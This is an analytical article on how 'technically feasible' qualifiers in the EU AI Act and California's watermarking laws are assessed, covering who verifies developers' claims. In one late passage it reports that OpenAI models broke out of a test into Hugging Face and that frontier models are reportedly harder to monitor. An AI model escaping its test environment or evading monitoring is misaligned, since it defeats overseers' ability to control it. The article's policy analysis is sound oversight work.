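# Can "as far as technically feasible" in AI safety law be judged independently of the developer?

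## What the feasibility and proportionality qualifiers say

Laws on artificial intelligence require companies to build protective measures into their systems, such as a hidden mark in generated pictures, a stop function, or a filter that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can promise that a mark will survive every edit or that no user will ever get past a filter, so legislators often require these measures only "as far as technically feasible" or in proportion to their cost. How much the law requires then depends on what is feasible. The company under the duty usually knows more about that than anyone else, and it also saves money if less is considered feasible.

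An invented dispute shows the difficulty. A company sells an image generator in the European Union and puts a watermark in every picture, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but the eye cannot. Officials crop one of the pictures and save it at a lower quality. The company's detection tool then finds no watermark, so the officials ask for a stronger one. The company answers that no stronger watermark is feasible, because a heavier pattern would visibly spoil the pictures and the known alternatives are incompatible with how its model generates them. That may be true, but the officials have only some pictures and the detection tool to judge it by, while the company has the model, the engineers and the results of any other methods it tried.

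The company in this story is the developer, which builds the AI system and bears the legal duty. EU law calls it the provider. Its watermark is a safeguard, a technical measure meant to reduce a risk. A feasibility qualifier is wording that limits a legal duty to what is technically feasible, while a proportionality qualifier limits a duty by weighing its cost or burden against the risk it reduces. Part of the difficulty is that legislators sometimes put both into one sentence.

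### The statutory wording

The watermark dispute falls under Article 50(2) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The article first imposes an unqualified duty on providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The qualifier does not appear until the next sentence, which requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" and with regard to the peculiarities of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. On the text alone, then, a developer can dispute how good its mark has to be, but not whether it needs one.

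Two further clauses apply to what the Act calls high-risk systems, which include those that affect access to education, jobs and essential services. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems. Under Article 14(3)(a), the developer builds oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". It may also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A developer that finds a built-in stop function infeasible must therefore still provide for some form of oversight, but the deployer carries out part of it.

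Article 9(5)(a), on risk management, has the qualifier in its purest form. It requires the developer to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and does not mention cost.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the three clauses. But it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 50(2), which has applied since 2 August 2026, is therefore the only one of the three that a developer can currently breach.

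The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that can readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this reliably. This qualifier does not include the word "feasible". If no reasonable measure could reliably prevent such images, the natural reading is that the developer may not sell the system, whereas under Article 50(2) the same technical failure would excuse the developer.

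California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, addressed the same problem by requiring a "latent disclosure" in generated images, video and audio, meaning hidden data that identify the developer, the system, the time of creation and the individual item. As of early September 2026, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* required the disclosure to convey this information "to the extent that it is technically feasible and reasonable", and to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove "to the extent it is technically feasible". The word "reasonable" let developers consider cost when deciding what information to include, but not when deciding how durable to make the disclosure.

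California changed that text on 30 September 2026 by enacting SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis of the bill, noted that the bill limited the information duty to what is "technically feasible" and dropped the words "and reasonable". On paper this makes the duty stricter, because a developer can no longer argue that a feasible measure is unreasonable. But according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary of the enacted version, the whole disclosure requirement now applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with. A developer that can embed only a fragile mark might argue that the mark the statute describes is not feasible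 for it, so it owes none. A court could equally hold that the developer must come as close as it can.

The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, gave developers some support for the argument when he wrote that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed his statement. The committee's list of California's definitions includes "minor modification" and "provenance data" but not technical feasibility.

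| Provision | Duty | Qualifier | What the developer still owes if it can feasibly do no more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 9(5)(a) | Eliminate or reduce risks through design | "in as far as technically feasible" | Control measures and information for the deployer; the remaining risk must be acceptable |
| EU, Article 14(3)(a) | Build human oversight into the system | "when technically feasible" | Oversight measures that the deployer carries out |
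| EU, Article 50(2) | Make marking effective, interoperable, robust and reliable | Technically feasible, having regard to content, cost and state of the art | A mark of lower quality |
| California, 2024 text | Embed a hidden, lasting disclosure | "technically feasible and reasonable" for the information; "technically feasible" for permanence | A disclosure that conveys less or is easier to remove |
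| California, from 30 September 2026 | The same, and state whether the system created or altered the content | "to the extent technically feasible", for the whole duty | Unclear; on one reading, nothing |

### How Article 9 came to speak of feasibility

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was stricter, requiring developers of high-risk systems to reduce or eliminate risks "as far as possible". The Commission took the wording from EU medical-device law, where it had refused to allow cost as a consideration. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called the standard unworkable. They objected partly to the expense, since a developer can nearly always do a little more, and the proposal had promised a proportionate burden. They also argued that such an indeterminate duty invites evasion, because a company has to stop reducing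 risk at some point but has no lawful reason for stopping at any particular one, so it will choose a point that suits it and not explain why.

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. Amendment 269 replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and added that the developer should involve experts and external stakeholders where relevant. Under Amendment 268, the developer would have to show that the remaining risk was "reasonably" judged acceptable and share its reasoning with the deployer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported the Parliament's approach because it involved reasonableness, some weighing of costs and benefits, and openness about how the judgement was reached.

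The final Act kept Amendment 269's phrase "technically feasible" but little of the text around it. It dropped "reasonably" from the acceptability test and the reference to outside experts from the feasibility clause. The second deletion matters for independence because that reference was the only place in Article 9 where the legislature came close to giving anyone other than the developer a part in judging feasibility.

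The new phrase is also not clearly more lenient than the old one. Neither "technically feasible" nor "possible" mentions money, although the first sounds softer. A reasonableness test remains in Article 9(3), which limits the whole article to risks that a developer can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. That amounts to a proportionality qualifier that applies before the feasibility clause. It fits awkwardly with the provisions that follow, because a risk that no developer can reasonably reduce may be one that nobody should accept.

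Article 9(5) also requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the draft article as a backup for the Act's other requirements. On his account, the legislature assumed that a system could meet all the other requirements and still be too dangerous, and Article 9 requires the developer to find the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

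A developer that has reduced a risk as far as technically feasible may still be barred from putting the system on the market. Suppose a system that ranks job applicants misjudges people with unusual careers. The developer retrains it, which halves the errors, and says that no further reduction is technically feasible. If everyone accepts this claim, the developer has satisfied Article 9(5)(a), which covers the system's design. It must still add controls where appropriate, such as human review of rejected applications, and give deployers the information they need. If the remaining errors are not acceptable, it may not put the system on the market, even if its account of the engineering is honest.

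The Act uses the phrase "is judged" without specifying who judges. For many high-risk systems, the developer does, by checking its own system and declaring that it conforms, a procedure called internal control. For some, the judge is a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to certify products before sale. The manufacturer usually pays this body. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on sale, may later disagree.

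Unlike Article 9, Article 50(2) does not also require the remaining risk to be acceptable. If the developer of an image generator persuades officials that no better watermark is feasible, a weak one is lawful, even if the images deceive many people. The meaning of "technically feasible" therefore matters more in Article 50(2) than in Article 9, and Article 50(2) is where the Commission has tried to define it.

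### The Commission's reading of Article 50(2)

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) cover the qualifier in paragraphs 80 to 88. Just before these, the Commission explains the four qualities a marking solution must have. Effectiveness means that it finds the developer's own marks and lets people tell the content from other content. Reliability is accuracy under normal conditions. Robustness is accuracy under varying conditions, including common alterations and adversarial attacks. Interoperability means that the marking and detection tools of different developers work together. Cropping and recompressing a picture are clearly common alterations, so the officials in the dispute have found a weakness in robustness, and the developer must rely on the qualifier.

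Paragraph 81 defines technically feasible solutions as those that developers can implement for the type of content in question with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices" and "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". Developers do not have to use solutions that are not yet developed or available on the market. Feasibility is "an objective notion" that does not vary with the means or skills of the company invoking it.

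Covington (2026), a law firm that commented on the draft published in May, took this last statement to mean that a small company cannot claim infeasibility merely because compliance would strain its budget. The feasibility test for watermarks is the same for companies of any size, whereas the Act's amended Article 17 lets a developer of high-risk systems run its quality management in proportion to the size of its organisation, as long as the level of protection is not lowered.

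The reference to available technology is hard to apply to methods that a developer has not released. Suppose a developer's research team has a stronger watermark working in the laboratory, but the company has never released it. The watermark is arguably "currently available", because the company's engineers can use it, but it is not "available on the market". The Commission does not resolve this. The case is plausible, because the developers with the best unreleased methods are likely to be the ones whose claims are in dispute. Outsiders may not know that the method exists.

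Feasible solutions must also match the state of the art, which the European Commission defines in paragraph 83 as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time". It is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, and practitioners accept it as good practice. It does not necessarily include research that is still experimental, so developers need not adopt every newly published technique. But the definition risks being circular, because if all the large developers settle for a fragile watermark, it starts to look like accepted good practice. Technical standards can counter this, as can a code of practice on marking, which developers may use to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

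The Commission expects developers to adapt their solutions as the state of the art changes, so a claim of infeasibility can become outdated. If the image company was right in August 2026, it could still be wrong by August 2027.

The Commission's account changed within a few months. According to Covington, the May draft said that no single marking technique met all four requirements at once, so developers needed a combination. Paragraph 72 of the final text allows a single technique or a combination, provided that the overall solution meets the requirements "to the legally required degree". The Commission had judged in the draft what present methods can do, but the final text leaves each developer to demonstrate it.

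Cost comes separately. In the statute it stands in the same breath as feasibility, as one of the things to take into account, and a developer could read the sentence as making an expensive solution infeasible. The European Commission pulls the two apart. What a given company can afford has no bearing on feasibility, but under paragraph 85 the expense of a solution may be disproportionate where the gain is marginal and adds little to people's ability to recognise artificial content. The cases that follow are narrow:

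- A system embedded in a physical product, such as a car's navigation, may use less robust marks in metadata (data attached to a file and easily stripped from it) if its output is mainly instructive and effective measures keep that output inside the product.
- Industrial and business applications need no marking at all if the output is strictly technical, only a limited and pre-defined group of professionals will see it, and nobody intends it to leave the company.
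- Content that a system generates in real time and the user consumes at once, as in a video game, may be exempt where marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed know that it is artificial.

A public image generator fits none of these cases. In the industrial and real-time cases, the Commission lets cost or infeasibility remove the marking duty altogether, whereas the qualifier in Article 50(2) applies to the quality of the marking. That may be sensible for a video game, but it goes further than the statutory text.

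The greatest tension is within paragraph 81 itself. It treats feasibility as objective but requires it to be assessed within the specific architecture concerned, which the developer chose. Some watermarks work by steering the model while it generates, and others alter the finished picture. Taken literally, the reference to architecture allows a developer whose system cannot steer generation to call the first kind infeasible. A company could then avoid a duty through its design choices, whether or not it meant to. An objective test would ask what a competent developer could have built, and might well find the watermark feasible.

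The two phrases can be partly reconciled, because the Commission excludes only a company's resources, not how its system is built. Other passages weigh against treating the system's design as fixed. Paragraph 11 requires developers to embed transparency in the system's design and operation by the time they put it on the market, which would mean little if they could use the design as an excuse for not complying. Paragraph 74 lets them apply marks inside the model, during generation or afterwards, and lets them use another supplier's solution. A developer that says its architecture makes marking infeasible should therefore have to explain why it cannot use any of these options. The argument is stronger for Article 9(5)(a), which requires risk reduction *through* design and development, so the existing design can hardly limit the duty to improve it.

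The evidence an authority needs also depends on the reading. If the qualifier refers to what a competent developer could build, published research and competitors' products provide much of the evidence. If it refers to whether a method would work in one particular system, the developer's own engineers are best placed to judge.

The European Commission states in paragraph 5 of its guidelines that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also interpret "technically feasible" within the meaning of Article 50(2). A court interpreting Article 9 or 14 might adopt that definition, and it would make some sense to give the phrase one meaning throughout the Act. But Article 50(2) mentions implementation costs and the feasibility clauses of Articles 9 and 14 do not, so anything the Commission wrote about cost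 applies poorly to those articles.

### Performance, availability and cost

"No stronger watermark is feasible" sounds like one claim. It usually contains several, and they need different evidence. Every such claim raises three questions.

*Performance* is what the safeguard achieves. In an invented example, the detection tool might find the watermark in 95 of 100 untouched pictures and in 40 of 100 after cropping and compression. Such results would measure how well the current watermark survives those two edits. An evaluator, meaning a person or organisation outside the developer that tests models or audits safety practices, could produce them with only the product and the detection tool. Other safeguards are harder to measure. An evaluator testing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may be looking for any safety-relevant capability, which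 is anything the system can do that affects safety. This includes dangerous abilities and protective functions, such as refusing a request for help with a weapon.

*Availability*, the central question in a feasibility qualifier, is whether the developer could build a better safeguard with present methods. Because this question concerns a watermark that the developer has not built, testing the existing one is not enough to answer it. The officials could crop and compress ten thousand pictures to measure the detection rate precisely, and the developer could accept the results but still claim that nobody can do better.

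To get further, the officials need a comparison. The best evidence is a rival's watermark that survives the same edits, or a prototype that works on the developer's own model. Either shows that somebody can do better, though the developer will probably object that the rival's model has a different architecture. Failure to find such an example proves much less, because a better watermark may be impossible or nobody with the skill and access may have tried to make one. The developer benefits from that uncertainty unless the law makes the developer bear the burden of proof.

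*Cost* is the question of whether the gain is worth the burden, financial or otherwise, and it is where proportionality qualifiers apply. The company in the dispute said that a heavier pattern would visibly spoil its pictures. It presented this as a limit of engineering, but the objection is about cost, because the company could make the stronger mark and dislikes the result. The objection may be valid under Article 50(2), which allows cost to be considered. Article 9(5)(a) has no such wording, so the developer would have to argue that the objection bears on what is reasonable or acceptable. The answer also depends partly on availability, because someone has to estimate the gain from a safeguard that may not exist yet.

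The amount of access a check requires depends on what is being checked. In independent verification, a body that the developer does not control tests the developer's claim, with enough access to reach its own answer. A user account and the detection tool may be enough to check the watermark's performance. Checking its availability may require access to the model, the production system and the records of what the developer tried and abandoned. To check cost, the body would need figures for speed, picture quality and expense, most of which the developer produces itself. Somebody with the authority to do so would then have to decide how much protection is worth how much money.

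## Who accepts or rejects a developer's claim

A developer's own staff are the first to accept its claim that nothing better is feasible. For most AI products, no outsider has to agree before release. An authority may examine the claim later, and a court after that, but what they can see and what they have to prove vary a good deal with the kind of system.

### The developer's file

For a high-risk system in the EU, the claim belongs in the technical documentation, which the developer must prepare before sale. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the developer has to record its main design choices, the reasons for them, and any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. The record should show, for example, whether its engineers rejected a stronger safeguard because it slowed the product down.

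At this stage the burden is on the developer. Article 11, which the European Union reworded in the Digital Omnibus, requires the developer's file to demonstrate that the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission's design of that form will determine whether it leaves room for developers to explain why they rejected a safeguard.

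Usually nobody outside the company reads the file before the system goes on sale. *Article 43*, which the European Commission publishes online with a summary, prescribes internal control for seven of the eight high-risk areas of use listed in the Act, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under this procedure, the developer checks its own quality management, compares the file with the Act's requirements and confirms that it built the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.

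The system that ranks job applicants falls under this procedure. If its developer claims that reducing errors further is infeasible and then passes internal control, the developer has in effect accepted its own claim.

The Commission can bring notified bodies into the seven areas without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it do so by delegated act, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

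### Notified bodies and the standards they apply

The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition at a distance. Here a developer may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. If neither exists, or if the developer has applied a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body, which it can normally choose.

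Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, and can demand further tests or run its own. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. A notified body that doubts a claim of infeasibility could therefore ask for a trial of the rejected method, but the Act does not oblige it to search for better methods that the developer never mentioned.

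Harmonised standards reduce the need for this outside check, so it matters who writes them. The European standardisation organisations write them at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC, which handle most of the work on AI, are associations of national standards bodies, and companies supply many of the experts on their committees. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

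The effect on feasibility depends on how the committee drafts the standard. The standard could set a limit, such as a maximum error rate, and a developer would gain little from arguing that it could do no better. But the standard could also just require the developer to document why it stopped reducing a risk. The presumption would then protect a developer that kept good records, even if nobody had tested its reasons.

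Notified bodies also assess some products that contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts, under the laws that already govern those products. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certifiers, mapped these procedures for the whole Act. They found a gap in how the Act classifies AI components in regulated products, which count as high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment. If the older law lets the manufacturer certify the product alone, the AI component does not become high-risk under this route, however much danger it adds.

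One example is custom-made medical software that informs life-and-death decisions. Medical-device law puts it in the highest risk class, but requires a third-party assessment of custom-made devices in that class only if they are implantable. The software is not implantable, so it needs no such assessment and is therefore not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

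Jacobs and colleagues also objected that many product procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The Omnibus, adopted after they finished their paper, addresses this objection. Its new Article 43(3) adds a quality management assessment to the product procedures and applies the Annex VII provisions on data, tests and access to the model. Some products can still avoid third-party assessment, however, and the article states that a manufacturer need not choose a third-party procedure merely because its product includes a high-risk AI system.

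The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for the third-party assessment of certain high-risk systems before sale. These are mainly biometric systems that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must have notified bodies do this work on its behalf. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly.

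### Inspection after sale

Market surveillance authorities can overrule a developer's own assessment of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the developer must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. To get the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and have either exhausted the tests and checks possible with the data and documents or found them insufficient.

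This order of steps suits questions about performance, because an authority can rerun the developer's tests on the job-ranking system and check the error rate. But for availability, meaning whether anyone could build something better, the most useful evidence is probably the record of abandoned experiments, which may be in neither the source code nor the official file. An authority can request that record under its general powers to demand documents if it knows or guesses that the experiments took place.

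None of this applies yet to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, sets these dates:

- On 2 December 2026 the grace period for marking ended. Developers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until then to comply with Article 50(2). The ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect on the same day.
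- From 2 December 2027 the high-risk duties apply to the eight listed areas of use.
- By 28 January 2028 notified bodies that already certify regulated products must apply for designation under the AI Act.
- From 2 August 2028 the high-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt unless their developers later make significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The developer of any other existing system may therefore never have to justify its safeguards under Article 9 if the design stays largely the same.

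National authorities also have to be ready. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. A state can have an authority without having notified a contact point, but many seem to have been late.

### Marking under Article 50(2)

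Article 50(2) does not require a conformity assessment, so the image company from the invented dispute decides for itself that its watermark is as robust as is feasible. It can release the generator without a certificate, and any objection comes afterwards. If the generator runs on the company's own model, only the AI Office can act against it. If it runs on another company's model, the case usually goes to a national authority.

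Under section 8 of the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, how these authorities treat a developer depends largely on whether it has signed an approved code of practice on marking. If it has, they will concentrate on whether it has followed the code. A developer that opts out of part of the code loses that advantage for that part.

Companies that have not signed the code must show by other means that they comply, and explain how their measures achieve this. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. These companies can also expect more requests for information and access, so that officials can test how robust the marking is.

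The officials can use the comparison in the gap analysis to judge availability. If the code prescribes a watermark that survives cropping and the image company says none is feasible, the company has to explain why others can provide one. Yicai reported that the first list of signatories to the marking code included more than 180 organisations, one of which was OpenAI.

Once a signatory has carried out the code's measures, officials have less reason to ask whether it could have done better. The code's drafters have then largely decided for every signatory what counts as feasible. If they set a low standard, it stays low until somebody revises the code or an authority looks beyond it.

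Anyone may complain to an authority about a missing or weak mark. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A company that honestly misjudged what was feasible can still have infringed Article 50(2), but the authority should consider whether the company acted negligently or intentionally when setting the fine.

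### From an investigation to the Court of Justice

Suppose that the image company did develop its own model, and that the AI Office doubts its story. The Omnibus lets the Office demand documents from such companies, enter their premises in the Union, copy records, question staff about those records, and order the companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors and order a company to keep its data. An official could ask the engineers which other watermarks they tried and why they dropped them. Of all the possible outside reviewers, the AI Office is the best equipped to answer the availability question, at least on paper.

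If the Office still doubts the claim, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can defend itself and see the file on agreed terms, which protect business secrets. It can also offer commitments, for instance to introduce a stronger watermark within six months. If the Office accepts them, it makes them binding and ends the case without ruling on whether the company could have used a stronger watermark from the start.

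Without commitments, the Office must adopt a decision that establishes the infringement. The Act has no general rule on the burden of proof, but it is fairly clear that the developer has to show how it complies when an authority asks, and that the authority has to prove the infringement before it imposes a fine. A developer that gives a poor explanation risks an investigation, but the authority will struggle to justify a penalty if nobody can establish what was feasible.

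The company can challenge the decision before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU judges usually give an authority some leeway on complex technical questions, but check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion. They would probably ask whether the AI Office had good grounds for finding a stronger watermark feasible, and leave the engineering to each side's experts. Challenges to national authorities' decisions go to national courts, which can refer questions about the meaning of "technically feasible" to the Court of Justice.

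### General-purpose models

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not limit these duties to what is technically feasible, but a developer claims much the same limit when it says its refusal filter is as strong as present methods allow.

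The AI Act does not require an outsider to test such a model before release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 and developers may sign, comes closer to requiring this. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarised the relevant clause in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an index of company practices. By its account, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They may have to give these evaluators access to the model's internal computations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

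The clause exempts a developer from using an external evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer makes the first judgement on both. To claim the first exemption, it has to know how dangerous the new model is, which an external evaluator would have helped to find out. The second is itself a kind of feasibility qualifier, and it applies to the check that might have tested the developer's other claims. The AI Office can question the use of either exemption, but probably only after the model is released.

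Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models, through the AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states. Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures, including that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

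The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules for evaluations. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can request access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers on which it runs. It can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company cannot see which weaknesses the testers are probing.

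Independent experts may do the testing. To judge their independence, the European Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas under the Code of Practice it appoints the evaluators.

Most of this will happen after release, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission act earlier in one case. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures and keep the model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. But somebody has to alert the Commission in time, because a developer does not need its permission to release a model.

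To fine a developer, the Commission must also give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and must find, under Article 101, that it acted intentionally or negligently. If the developer of a general-purpose model was wrong about feasibility but had sound reasons at the time, it could have a defence to the fine. The Commission could still use Article 93 to make the developer improve the safeguard.

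### The United States

SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, largely avoids the question of feasibility because it does not prescribe how strong a safeguard must be. A large developer must publish and follow its own safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to involve any. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but has to prove the case in court.

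Ziosi (2026) describes this as trusting the companies, which have much of the expertise, while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. The description appears in *Trust but Verify*, a November report by a Carnegie Endowment team under Scott Singer. The team also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without capable evaluators, the state can check whether a company followed its framework but can hardly tell whether the framework's commitments were modest to begin with.

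The same team notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and neither law requires outside approval before release. Illinois's SB 315 resembles SB 53 in overall design but may treat auditors differently.

Two other California bills deal with outside assessors. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a stronger defence if sued for harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. It would make auditors easier to find and hold to account, but would not require a developer to hire one before releasing a model.

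A judge would have to apply the feasibility qualifier in California's marking law. As passed in 2024, the law lets the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel sue a developer for $5,000 per violation. No agency approves the mark beforehand.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise by releasing a model against its auditor's advice would not be breaking the law.

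| Route | Who decides | What they can see | When | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk system, internal control | The developer | Everything | Before sale | The developer documents compliance to its own satisfaction |
| EU high-risk system, third-party assessment | A notified body | File, quality management and data; the trained model if other means fail | Before sale | The developer must satisfy the body |
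| EU high-risk system on the market | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office | File and data; source code if other means fail | After sale | The developer shows conformity on request; the authority must justify an order |
| EU marking, Article 50(2) | The developer, then a national authority or the AI Office | Outputs and documents; the system on request | Outside check only after release | The developer explains its measures; the authority proves an infringement |
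| EU general-purpose model, Code of Practice | The developer, with evaluators it appoints | The access that the Code calls adequate | Before release, with two exceptions | The developer must justify using an exception |
| EU general-purpose model, enforcement | The Commission | Up to the access that employees have | Usually after release; interim measures can come earlier | The Commission proves the infringement, and at least negligence for a fine |
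| EU court review | The EU courts, or national courts for national decisions | The case file and the parties' evidence | After an authority's decision | The authority defends its findings |
| California's SB 53 | The developer; a court if the state sues | Published frameworks and reports | Disclosure at release, enforcement afterwards | The state proves a violation |
| White House Accord | The company, with an external auditor | No legal right of access | No binding date | Nobody has a legal duty |

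The law requires an outside check before release only for some biometric systems and some regulated products in the EU, and only once the high-risk duties apply. For frontier models, such a check depends on a code that developers choose to sign.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent the first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler is probably right because his firm represents such developers. One set of requests covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The AI Office can now find out how often developers rely on the Code's exceptions, and why.

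The requests came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report from cash.ch).

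Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official answered them in an Italian report, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the courts accept that reading, the Commission can examine a developer's safeguards before release only if those safeguards have already failed.

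By late November it had sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), these concern the number of incidents, the changes the companies have made since, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer could use the last point to claim that adequate monitoring is no longer feasible. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to believe this and whether to accept the release of a model that nobody can monitor properly.

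Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, but so far the Commission has mostly asked questions.

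The ban on non-consensual sexual images, with its test of "reasonable and adequate" safety measures, may lead to a ruling sooner. Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. A national judge may therefore be the first outsider to rule on whether a developer could have done more, even if no regulator brings a case.

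## The case for independent verification before deployment

A judge who hears a complaint about a sexual image sees the safeguard only after it has failed. Supporters of independent verification before deployment want somebody other than the developer to test the safeguard, and the developer's claims about it, before the public gets the product. Most of them have frontier models and large catastrophes in mind, and few discuss the words "technically feasible". Their reasoning applies to those words all the same. It has four premises:

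1. The developer profits from a low estimate of what is feasible.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence.
3. A qualifier sets no limit if the party it binds decides what it means.
4. Some harms are irreversible once a product is out.

Only the premise about irreversible harm explains why the check has to come before release. The other premises would equally justify sending in a well-equipped inspector a month after release.

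### The conflict of interest

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained in a Stanford keynote that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She warned that this can bias the results and make them hard to apply outside the test setting, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

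Claims of infeasibility are harder to check than test scores, because others can at least try to reproduce a score. A company can honestly say that it knows of no stronger watermark if it gave one engineer a month to look for one. It then saves the cost of both a more thorough search and the watermark itself. The case for independent verification therefore does not assume that developers lie.

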